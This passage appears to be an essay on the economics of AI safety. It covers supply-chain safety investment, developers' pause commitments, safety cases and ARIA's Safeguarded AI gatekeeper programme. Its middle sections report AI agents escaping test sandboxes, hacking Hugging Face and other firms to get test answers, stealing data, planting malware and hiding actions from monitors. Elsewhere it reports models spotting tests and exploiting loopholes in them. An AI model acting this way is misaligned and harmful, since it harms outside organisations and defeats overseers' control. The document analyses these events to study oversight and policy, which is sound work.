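*c* = *a* + *b*/*N*^*β*, where *N* = *k* + *n*^*ρ*.

Here *a* is the cost that no amount of safety training can remove, *b* measures how expensive the avoidable accidents are, and *β* measures how quickly training reduces them. *N* is the total amount of useful safety training. General examples help an agency less than its own examples do, so *ρ* is between 0 and 1. If *ρ* is ½, 625 general examples help as much as 25 of the agency's own.

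Let *A* be the amount by which an agency's profit falls when its cost per unit rises by one, and let *λ* be the price of one of its own examples. The agency adds examples until the next one saves exactly what it costs:

*β·A·b*/*N*^(*β* + 1) = *λ*.

With *β* = 1, *A·b* = £400,000 and *λ* = £10, this gives *N* = 200. If the provider has already supplied the equivalent of 25, the agency adds 175.

That is more than would suit the agencies and the provider as a group. When one agency makes its chatbot safer, its costs fall and it takes customers from the others. The agency counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry they cancel out. In Tsoy's model an agency's *A* exceeds the industry's by a factor of

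(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*),

where *m* is the number of agencies and *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With ten agencies and *γ* = ½, the factor is 4. Because *N* grows with the square root of *A* when *β* is 1, each agency wants 200 examples where 100 would maximise the industry's profit.

"Overinvestment" would be misleading here, because the best number rises from 100 to about 194 if we add the benefit customers get from cheaper services. That figure still excludes any harm the accidents cause customers.

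The provider has the opposite problem. Suppose that a general example costs it £1. Raising *n* from 625 to 2,500 would cost £1,875 and would double the value of the general training, from 25 examples to 50. Each agency could then buy 25 fewer examples of its own and save £250, or £2,500 across all ten. But the provider pays for the training before the bargaining starts, and if the two sides are equally strong bargainers, it recovers only half of that saving through a flat fee. It would spend £1,875 to receive £1,250, so it stays at 625. In general it chooses

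*n* = (*φ·m·ρ·λ*/*λ*ₚ)^(1/(1 − *ρ*)),

where *λ*ₚ is the price of a general example and *φ* is the provider's bargaining power, here ½. The number that would maximise the industry's profit, given how the agencies respond, comes from the same formula without *φ*.

In this example the provider's low spending doesn't make the chatbots less safe, because each agency brings its own total up to 200 either way. The only difference is that the work costs more when the agencies do it. Tsoy also finds that moving part of the existing liability from the clients to the provider changes only the fees, since the provider passes the cost on. As long as the loss stays inside the supply chain, it doesn't much matter which company bears it.

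Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk, and his formulas show why that matters. Suppose outsiders bore 99% of the accident costs, so that *A·b* fell from £400,000 to £4,000. The provider would cut its general examples to about 464, worth about 22 of an agency's own, and the agencies would add none. Avoidable accidents would be about nine times as frequent. This extension is only an illustration, because the model assumes that accidents happen in proportion to use and become steadily rarer with training. Nobody has the record of past catastrophes needed to check either assumption.

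### Work that nobody checks

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, consider losses that fall on people outside the supply chain. They argue that the cost of having AI do a task will keep falling, while the cost of checking the result will fall much more slowly because people have limited time. AI will therefore do a growing amount of work that is too expensive to check, and companies will find it profitable to use that work unchecked and leave other people with much of the risk.

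For example, an AI agent does a job worth £100 for £1, and a person could check it thoroughly for £30. Without a check, mistakes cause £50 of harm on average, of which the company bears £10. The company earns £89 if it skips the check and £69 if it pays for one. The job creates £49 of value without the check and £69 with it when everyone's losses are counted.

Tsoy's clients invest in safety because they pay for every accident, whereas this company pays for only a fifth of them. Each result can be right for a different kind of harm. Catalini and colleagues don't measure how much risk companies are passing on. They also advise companies to treat verification as a competitive advantage, because customers will pay for work that someone takes responsibility for.

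They use "verification" to mean checking by people, and proof could make some of that checking affordable. They warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both systems may have the same blind spots. This warning applies to a specification that an AI wrote and nobody read, but not to a proof checker.

### Promises to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It replaced the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

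This is the best evidence from the developers' own conduct for the market-failure argument. Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful, yet it decided that being careful alone would put it at too great a disadvantage. There is also a less selfish reason for the change. If five companies are building similar models, a pause by one removes only a small part of the danger.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead urged the industry in an essay of 12 September 2026 to slow down together so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In the profit table above, a company would behave this way if it preferred the careful outcome but didn't trust its rivals to choose it. A leading company might also behave this way if it wanted rules that smaller rivals would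 struggle to meet.

Anthropic had not slowed down. On 5 November the evaluation organisation METR published a review, based on internal data and interviews, which found that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR's comparison covers a whole year, so it can't show what changed after the essay. Anthropic also redacted much of the review, partly to avoid showing rivals how to go faster.

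By early December Amodei had published a second essay. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that it sets out five things legislation should include. OpenAI had meanwhile proposed a way to measure the industry's progress, which might help companies trust one another to slow down.

### Break-ins and pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to find the answers to the test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data from one company and planted malware at another.

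Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about these break-ins only because the developers chose to disclose them. That is true of Anthropic's, but Hugging Face announced the attack on it several days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. The public would therefore have known about that attack anyway, though perhaps not who was responsible. Freedman runs an organisation that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies. He and Hadfield use "verification" to mean outside evaluation, not proof.

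No law forced the developers to stop work, yet they did.

| 2026 | Who was exposed to harm | What the developer gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three companies | Those companies | Outside cybersecurity tests, and some riskier training for several weeks |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| An OpenAI research model gets onto the internet | Nobody outside named | 11 days of training its most capable models |
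| GPT-6.1 Astra fails to stay within its authorised scope in tests | Nobody outside, since OpenAI did not release it | A release planned for October |

OpenAI also moved resources to safety during the first pause, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the September pause to agents that had been probing government websites. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

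The simplest version of the market-failure argument, that a company never gives up progress to protect outsiders, is therefore false. But OpenAI had its own reasons to stop. The agents were getting past its controls, and Hugging Face was an identifiable victim that could publicise the attack. A developer has much less reason to stop when the harm is hard to trace or hasn't happened yet.

The pauses were also short, 25 days in total, and the first covered only some of OpenAI's training. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that it restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the second pause began. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but it had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November. Mowshowitz put the new model level with Anthropic's latest on one broad index of ability and three points behind on another. We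 can't tell how OpenAI would have done without the pauses, but it stayed among the leaders.

We also don't know how much of the total loss OpenAI bore. It paid for its own investigation and lost some training time. The organisations its agents visited had to pay for their own investigations, and most of their costs are not public.

### The assurance the developers chose

OpenAI relied mainly on testing before it restarted. It cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitoring. That is a modest claim, since a capable agent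 may be able to exploit a more difficult route.

One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program. An attacker could run his own code on a computer by sending Brotli malicious data. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in their source code in February but had not released a new version. Either a proof that the program handles memory safely or an ordinary update would probably have prevented the flaw.

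OpenAI also uses software to monitor what its agents do. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and reported several weaknesses on 22 October, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers have not confirmed this.

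On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to appoint them, but he says the agreements fall short of Altman's promise because the assessors do not get the same access as employees. According to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, OpenAI and Anthropic came close to agreeing to test each other's models. Such an agreement could help build the trust that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield thought necessary.

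In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of these measures are voluntary. A safety case is more demanding. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The French state required one for Line 14 of the Paris metro. For AI, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several arguments a developer could make. The developer might show that its model can't cause a disaster, that its controls would stop the model from causing one, or that the model could cause one but can be trusted not to.

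A simple safety case for agents in training might rest on a closed environment that stops 99% of attempts to break out and monitoring that catches 95% of the rest. One attempt in 2,000 would then succeed, so 10,000 attempts would lead to five escapes. If the agents found a way to hide from the monitoring, the same number of attempts would lead to 100. The written safety case can look equally convincing in both situations if nobody has found the weakness yet.

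Test results are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested, and exploit loopholes in the tests. A proof about the closed environment would avoid this weakness as long as its assumptions held. No frontier developer is known to have required a machine-checked proof before training or releasing a model. The developers have the means to write some of these proofs, since their own models wrote many of the proofs on recent benchmarks.

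### Spending too little on safety, and too little on proof

A developer can spend too little on safety without spending too little on proof. The table uses invented figures for a developer that bears 2% of the harm its agents cause. Each measure's benefit is what it would add to the measures above it.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Worth to the developer | Does it buy? | Would society gain? |
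|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block internet access in training | £500,000 | £30m | £600,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor every action | £4m | £20m | £400,000 | No | Yes |
| Admit outside assessors | £3m | £10m | £200,000 | No | Yes |
| Prove that the closed environment holds | £12m | £8m | £160,000 | No | No |

The developer spends £500,000 a year, while society would want it to spend £7.5m. Even so, the developer is right not to buy the proof. A law that required only the proof would cost £12m and leave the other two gaps open.

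The last row depends heavily on the cost of proof. If AI reduced that cost to £2m, society would gain from the proof, but the developer would still decline it. The proof would also be worth more if agents learned to defeat the monitoring, because it would then prevent harm that the monitoring used to prevent. Real closed environments run on large operating systems and complicated drivers for graphics processors, which nobody has fully verified, so the cost today may be much higher than £12m.

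A court could eventually make this comparison for a developer. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat's owners at fault for not having a working radio. Most tugs of the time had none either, but the court reasoned that a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. In 1947 the same judge, Learned Hand, wrote the reasoning as a formula, under which a company is negligent if a precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. With *r* added, this formula is society's version of the adoption rule. If proving a closed environment became cheap enough, a developer without a proof could lose such a case even if none of its competitors had a proof either.

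## The British Safeguarded AI programme: an attempt to make verified AI pay its way

A court can make a developer pay for skipping a proof only after someone has been harmed, but a government can act earlier by funding proofs itself. The British funder ARIA has committed £59m to its Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

In early 2024 Dalrymple set out the programme's aims in what ARIA calls a programme thesis. He listed three objections he wanted to disprove: that nobody can specify safety in the real world, that AI with proven safety could not compete, and that nobody would use it because "the economy would only adopt mainstream AI instead". Advocates of a mandate also make this last prediction. To refute it, he wanted at least one organisation to run a verified AI system in its everyday operations.

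### How a gatekeeper would work

Dalrymple's plan was to use powerful AI without having to trust it. A safeguard that he called a gatekeeper would let an AI system work only after somebody had proved that it met a safety limit. For a battery on a town's electricity grid, the steps would be:

1. Engineers and language models write a world model of the grid, including the ways each part can fail. The language models draft it from scientific papers, spreadsheets and measurements, and people review every change.
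2. The people affected agree on a limit for harm. Dalrymple's example is a chance below 1 in 10,000 that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
3. Developers train a controller, the AI system that will operate the battery, in a way that makes it easier to verify.
4. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller stays within the limit from every starting condition the world model allows.
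5. A small proof checker, itself formally verified, examines the proof. If the proof is valid, people decide whether to put the controller to work.

Step 4 may be too hard for a large neural network, so Dalrymple also considered checking each action just before the controller takes it. Suppose the town depends on a 20-megawatt generator, and a replacement takes 15 minutes to start if it fails. The battery must always hold enough to fill that gap, which is

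20 × ¼ = 5 megawatt-hours.

The battery holds 10, and the controller tries to sell 6 because the price is high. Only 4 would remain, so the software blocks the sale and switches control to a simpler backup, which does not use the battery. The backup doesn't have to trade well, but engineers must have proved that it can maintain the power supply from whatever state the controller leaves the battery in.

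That calculation assumes only one generator fails at a time. If two 20-megawatt generators could fail together, the battery would need 10 megawatt-hours, so the guarantee depends on a sound estimate, from the world model, of how likely a joint failure is. Such estimates are far easier to make for a grid than for the viruses and brains in Dickson's objections, because engineers understand the grid's physics and have years of measurements.

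### Whom ARIA expected to buy it

Dalrymple accepted that people would not buy a system for its safety unless they found it an acceptable substitute for less safe ones. He therefore looked for industries that wanted to automate but held back because AI was too unreliable. At the programme's launch, ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gave balancing electricity grids and optimising clinical trials as examples. The thesis also proposed supply chains and mobile phone networks.

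The programme needed problems that experts already understood and could measure, with an existing method to compare against. Solving one at full scale had to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The programme aimed to show that a verified system could beat current practice in both performance and robustness. Entertainment and advertising were poor candidates because reliability matters less there.

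ARIA also set the ownership rules with sales in mind. The basic tools would be free for anyone to use, which avoids having to find companies to share their cost. Teams that built products with those tools could keep ownership of their models and software.

These choices favour adoption in almost every part of the adoption rule. A grid operator bears much of the loss from a blackout and so has reason to pay for reliability, ARIA pays part of the cost, and a proof can cover the problem. If no buyer had appeared even then, the pessimists would have had strong evidence. A sale would have shown only that customers pay for safety they need themselves, and would have been weak evidence of what a developer would do if its model might help a stranger make a pathogen.

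### When rivals would agree to wait

Dalrymple also hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade rival developers or countries to use their most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers for some years. During that time they would use it to build defences against AI that escapes human control. He argued that rivals could find this worthwhile if the restrictions lasted less than 15 years and the restricted AI earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would.

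An appendix to the 2024 thesis gives the calculation. Two players each choose either a safe design or mainstream AI, and then race. Winning with mainstream AI that causes no disaster is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to both players. The main assumptions are:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that mainstream AI causes a disaster | 50% |
| Chance that a safe design causes one | 0.6% |
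| Chance that a safe player beats a mainstream one | 5% |
| What the loser keeps if mainstream AI wins safely | 10% |
| What the loser keeps if a safe design wins | at least 99% of the winner's share |
| Yearly discount on future income | 5.33% |

If both players make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A player who loses to a safe design does well because Dalrymple assumed that the design's owner would share the benefits.

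A safe design earns only a fraction *a* of the normal income for *T* years, and all of it afterwards. If *g* is the share of the total value that arrives after year *T*, the player keeps

*K* = *a*(1 − *g*) + *g*, where *g* = 1/1.0533^*T*.

Suppose the wait lasts ten years and the safe design earns 16.9% of normal income in the meantime, as Dalrymple expected after a successful programme. Then 59.5% of the value comes after the wait, so *K* is 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66. The next table shows what each choice is worth to a player.

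| | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.51 comes mostly from winning 95% of the time and avoiding disaster in half of those cases, which gives 0.475. The other 0.03 comes from the few races that the safe rival wins and shares.

Each player does best by matching the other, whether that means waiting or racing, so an agreement to wait could hold without anyone to enforce it. Economists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. Compared with racing, waiting leaves a player 0.15 better off if the rival also waits and 0.20 worse off if the rival races, so a player should wait only if it thinks the rival is at least 57% likely to wait.

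ARIA thought the programme could help by changing what the players believed. It suggested that people in 2024 expected the safe route to take about 30 years and to earn about 3% of normal income until then. The same formulas give the value of each choice under those beliefs and under the ones ARIA hoped to create.

| | Years | Income while waiting | Both wait | Racing against a rival who waits | Both race | Confidence in the rival needed to wait |
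|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.28 | Waiting never pays |
| Beliefs after success | 13 | 6% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 87% |
| Expected reality after success | 10 | 16.9% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 57% |

Under the 2024 beliefs, both players would be worse off if they both waited than if they both raced, so neither would want an agreement to wait, even if a third party enforced it.

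### What the agreement depends on

Much of this depends on the 50% chance of disaster, which Dalrymple chose as the least confident estimate, without evidence from past disasters. A developer that puts the chance at 10% would value racing at 0.89 and waiting at 0.66 if its rival waits. Both players would then race, although each would get only about 0.5. In this example, the agreement holds without enforcement only if the players think mainstream AI has at least a 34% chance of causing disaster.

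The discount rate matters too. Dalrymple used the Federal Reserve's interest rate at the time, but technology investors usually expect higher returns. At 10% a year, a ten-year wait would no longer be worthwhile even if the rival waited too.

The 0.6% figure assumes that a safe design removes almost 99% of the risk. With the other figures unchanged, the agreement would still hold if the design removed a little more than half of the risk, so the proofs would not have to be perfect. But they would have to cover far more than any proof does today, because nobody can yet specify what makes an answer harmful.

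When the 2024 thesis appeared, one reader objected that forgoing up to 95% of AI's value was too large a sacrifice for the idea to spread on its own, and that without worldwide enforcement somebody would drop the restrictions. The 95% figure exaggerates the loss because the restriction is temporary. A player who waits 14 years at 5% of normal income still keeps 51% of the total value. With a 13-year wait, the agreement would barely hold even if the safe design earned nothing during it, so the length of the wait matters much more than the 5% earned while waiting.

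The objection about enforcement is stronger. With a 14-year wait and 5% of normal income, waiting is worth 0.504 and racing against a rival who waits is worth 0.500, so a player would need to be 98% sure that its rival would wait before waiting itself. With a 15-year wait, racing is worth slightly more. The case for waiting is weaker still with more rivals. If each of five rivals were 99% likely to wait, the chance that all five would wait is only 95%.

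Proofs could provide some of the missing confidence. Dalrymple wanted the free tools to let developers and governments check the proofs for one another's AI systems, and so verify compliance with agreed rules instead of relying on promises. But a valid proof about one system doesn't show whether its owner is hiding another, and finding hidden systems would still take inspectors.

### What the pilots learned about demand

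ARIA had planned to fund applications last, but critics worried that the tools would not fit any real use. ARIA therefore moved this funding earlier so that teams could study customers' needs while work on the theory continued.

In April 2025 ARIA announced funding for nine small application projects, including two led from Oxford. One of the Oxford projects aimed to calculate guarantees for AI systems that manage companies' routine processes (University of Oxford, 2025). The team, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, planned to use PRISM, a program that calculates the probability that a process goes wrong. For example, if an AI system sent 2% of insurance claims to the wrong department and staff caught 95% of those mistakes, one claim in 1,000 would stay in the wrong department. A program like PRISM helps with real processes, which have many more steps and errors that can affect one another.

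The most informative work on demand came from a team studying drug supply chains, led by the founders of the start-up HASH. They interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified the most promising uses for verified AI. ARIA says the team is working with industrial partners to build and test products that would cut costs and deliver more drugs on time.

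Eighty interviews is a serious attempt to find customers, and more than five times as many as Karner and colleagues conducted on British defence. But interviewees can describe a problem without being willing to pay for the solution, and ARIA's summary gives no figure for how many would pay extra for a guarantee. A good unverified system might offer cost savings and punctual deliveries too.

In its late November 2026 account of the programme, ARIA mentioned no organisation that had put a gatekeeper into production. ARIA had originally planned to follow the pilots with two to four full teams, each using the programme's finished tools in a different industry, but it cancelled that stage before any team started.

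### The change of course

ARIA made the first cut in November 2025. It had planned to give £18m to a single British organisation to train AI models for the gatekeeper, including models that could write world models and search for proofs, but it withdrew the offer shortly before applications closed.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that general-purpose models would soon be able to do much of the work without special training. He already thought ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant. When a colleague asked why they didn't stop at once, he agreed that they should, and ARIA moved the £18m to the tools.

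In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned funding round for physical systems such as grids and supply chains and made cybersecurity its priority. Existing pilots would run to their scheduled end, and a few might get extensions. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director.

Ammann's new thesis of May 2026 gives two reasons for the changes. AI had advanced faster than the programme's founders expected, and "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". ARIA would now concentrate on making society harder to attack, which helps even if developers never agree to restrict their AI.

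Cybersecurity suits that aim because companies can deploy new software much faster than they can rebuild a power grid, and because better AI also helps attackers. Dalrymple suggested starting with a verified firewall for the connections that control power and water systems. Many of these connections once ran over dedicated wires and now cross the internet. HACMS, the American programme that protected a helicopter with seL4, also provided a precedent. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

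In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA offered £20m to teams that would use AI to verify important software. It has since backed eight projects with £22m. Their targets include software that confines AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android phones. In the call that funded Donaldson's Keystone project, ARIA asks teams to work in eight-week sprints, after which a separate group attacks what they have built.

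### Why the claim remains untested

ARIA never had a finished gatekeeper to offer grid operators or drug companies, so the programme neither confirmed nor disproved the prediction that the economy would choose mainstream AI. ARIA's decision to stop training special models is slightly encouraging for voluntary adoption, because it expected ordinary AI to make proofs cheaper.

ARIA's reason for giving up the round on physical systems is less encouraging. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than the general-purpose chatbot, and had thought developers might keep their most dangerous models off the open market. Customers who wanted those models' abilities would then have had a strong reason to accept a gatekeeper. ARIA now says that rapid progress has proved that hypothesis false. Developers released the models, so customers can buy mainstream AI today without waiting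 for anybody to write a world model. This fits the pessimists' prediction, but ARIA inferred it from what developers released and did not observe customers choosing between mainstream AI and AI behind a gatekeeper.

The judgement about international consensus concerns governments and rival developers more than ordinary buyers. In Dalrymple's model, the players have to trust each other before either will wait. More than a decade is a long wait for companies that release new models every few months.

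Dalrymple's 2024 test required an organisation to keep a verified system in production. Under ARIA's 2026 thesis, the programme succeeds, in a narrow sense, if it produces convincing demonstrations and the tools behind them before it ends in late 2027. Ammann expects other people to build the most important applications after that. She says it is still unclear how verified products will reach everyday use and who will maintain the free tools. The Australian seL4 team faced a similar problem when CSIRO stopped funding it.

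If companies install the verified security software, that will be only partial evidence of demand, because ARIA will have paid for the proofs. Whether they pay to maintain the proofs after the grants end will be better evidence. Suppose ARIA spends £3m verifying a component, and keeping it verified as its code changes costs £300,000 a year. Twenty companies sharing that annual cost would each need to pay £15,000. If they pay, they value the proof itself. If they let it lapse but keep using the software, they probably would have taken the free component without the proof.
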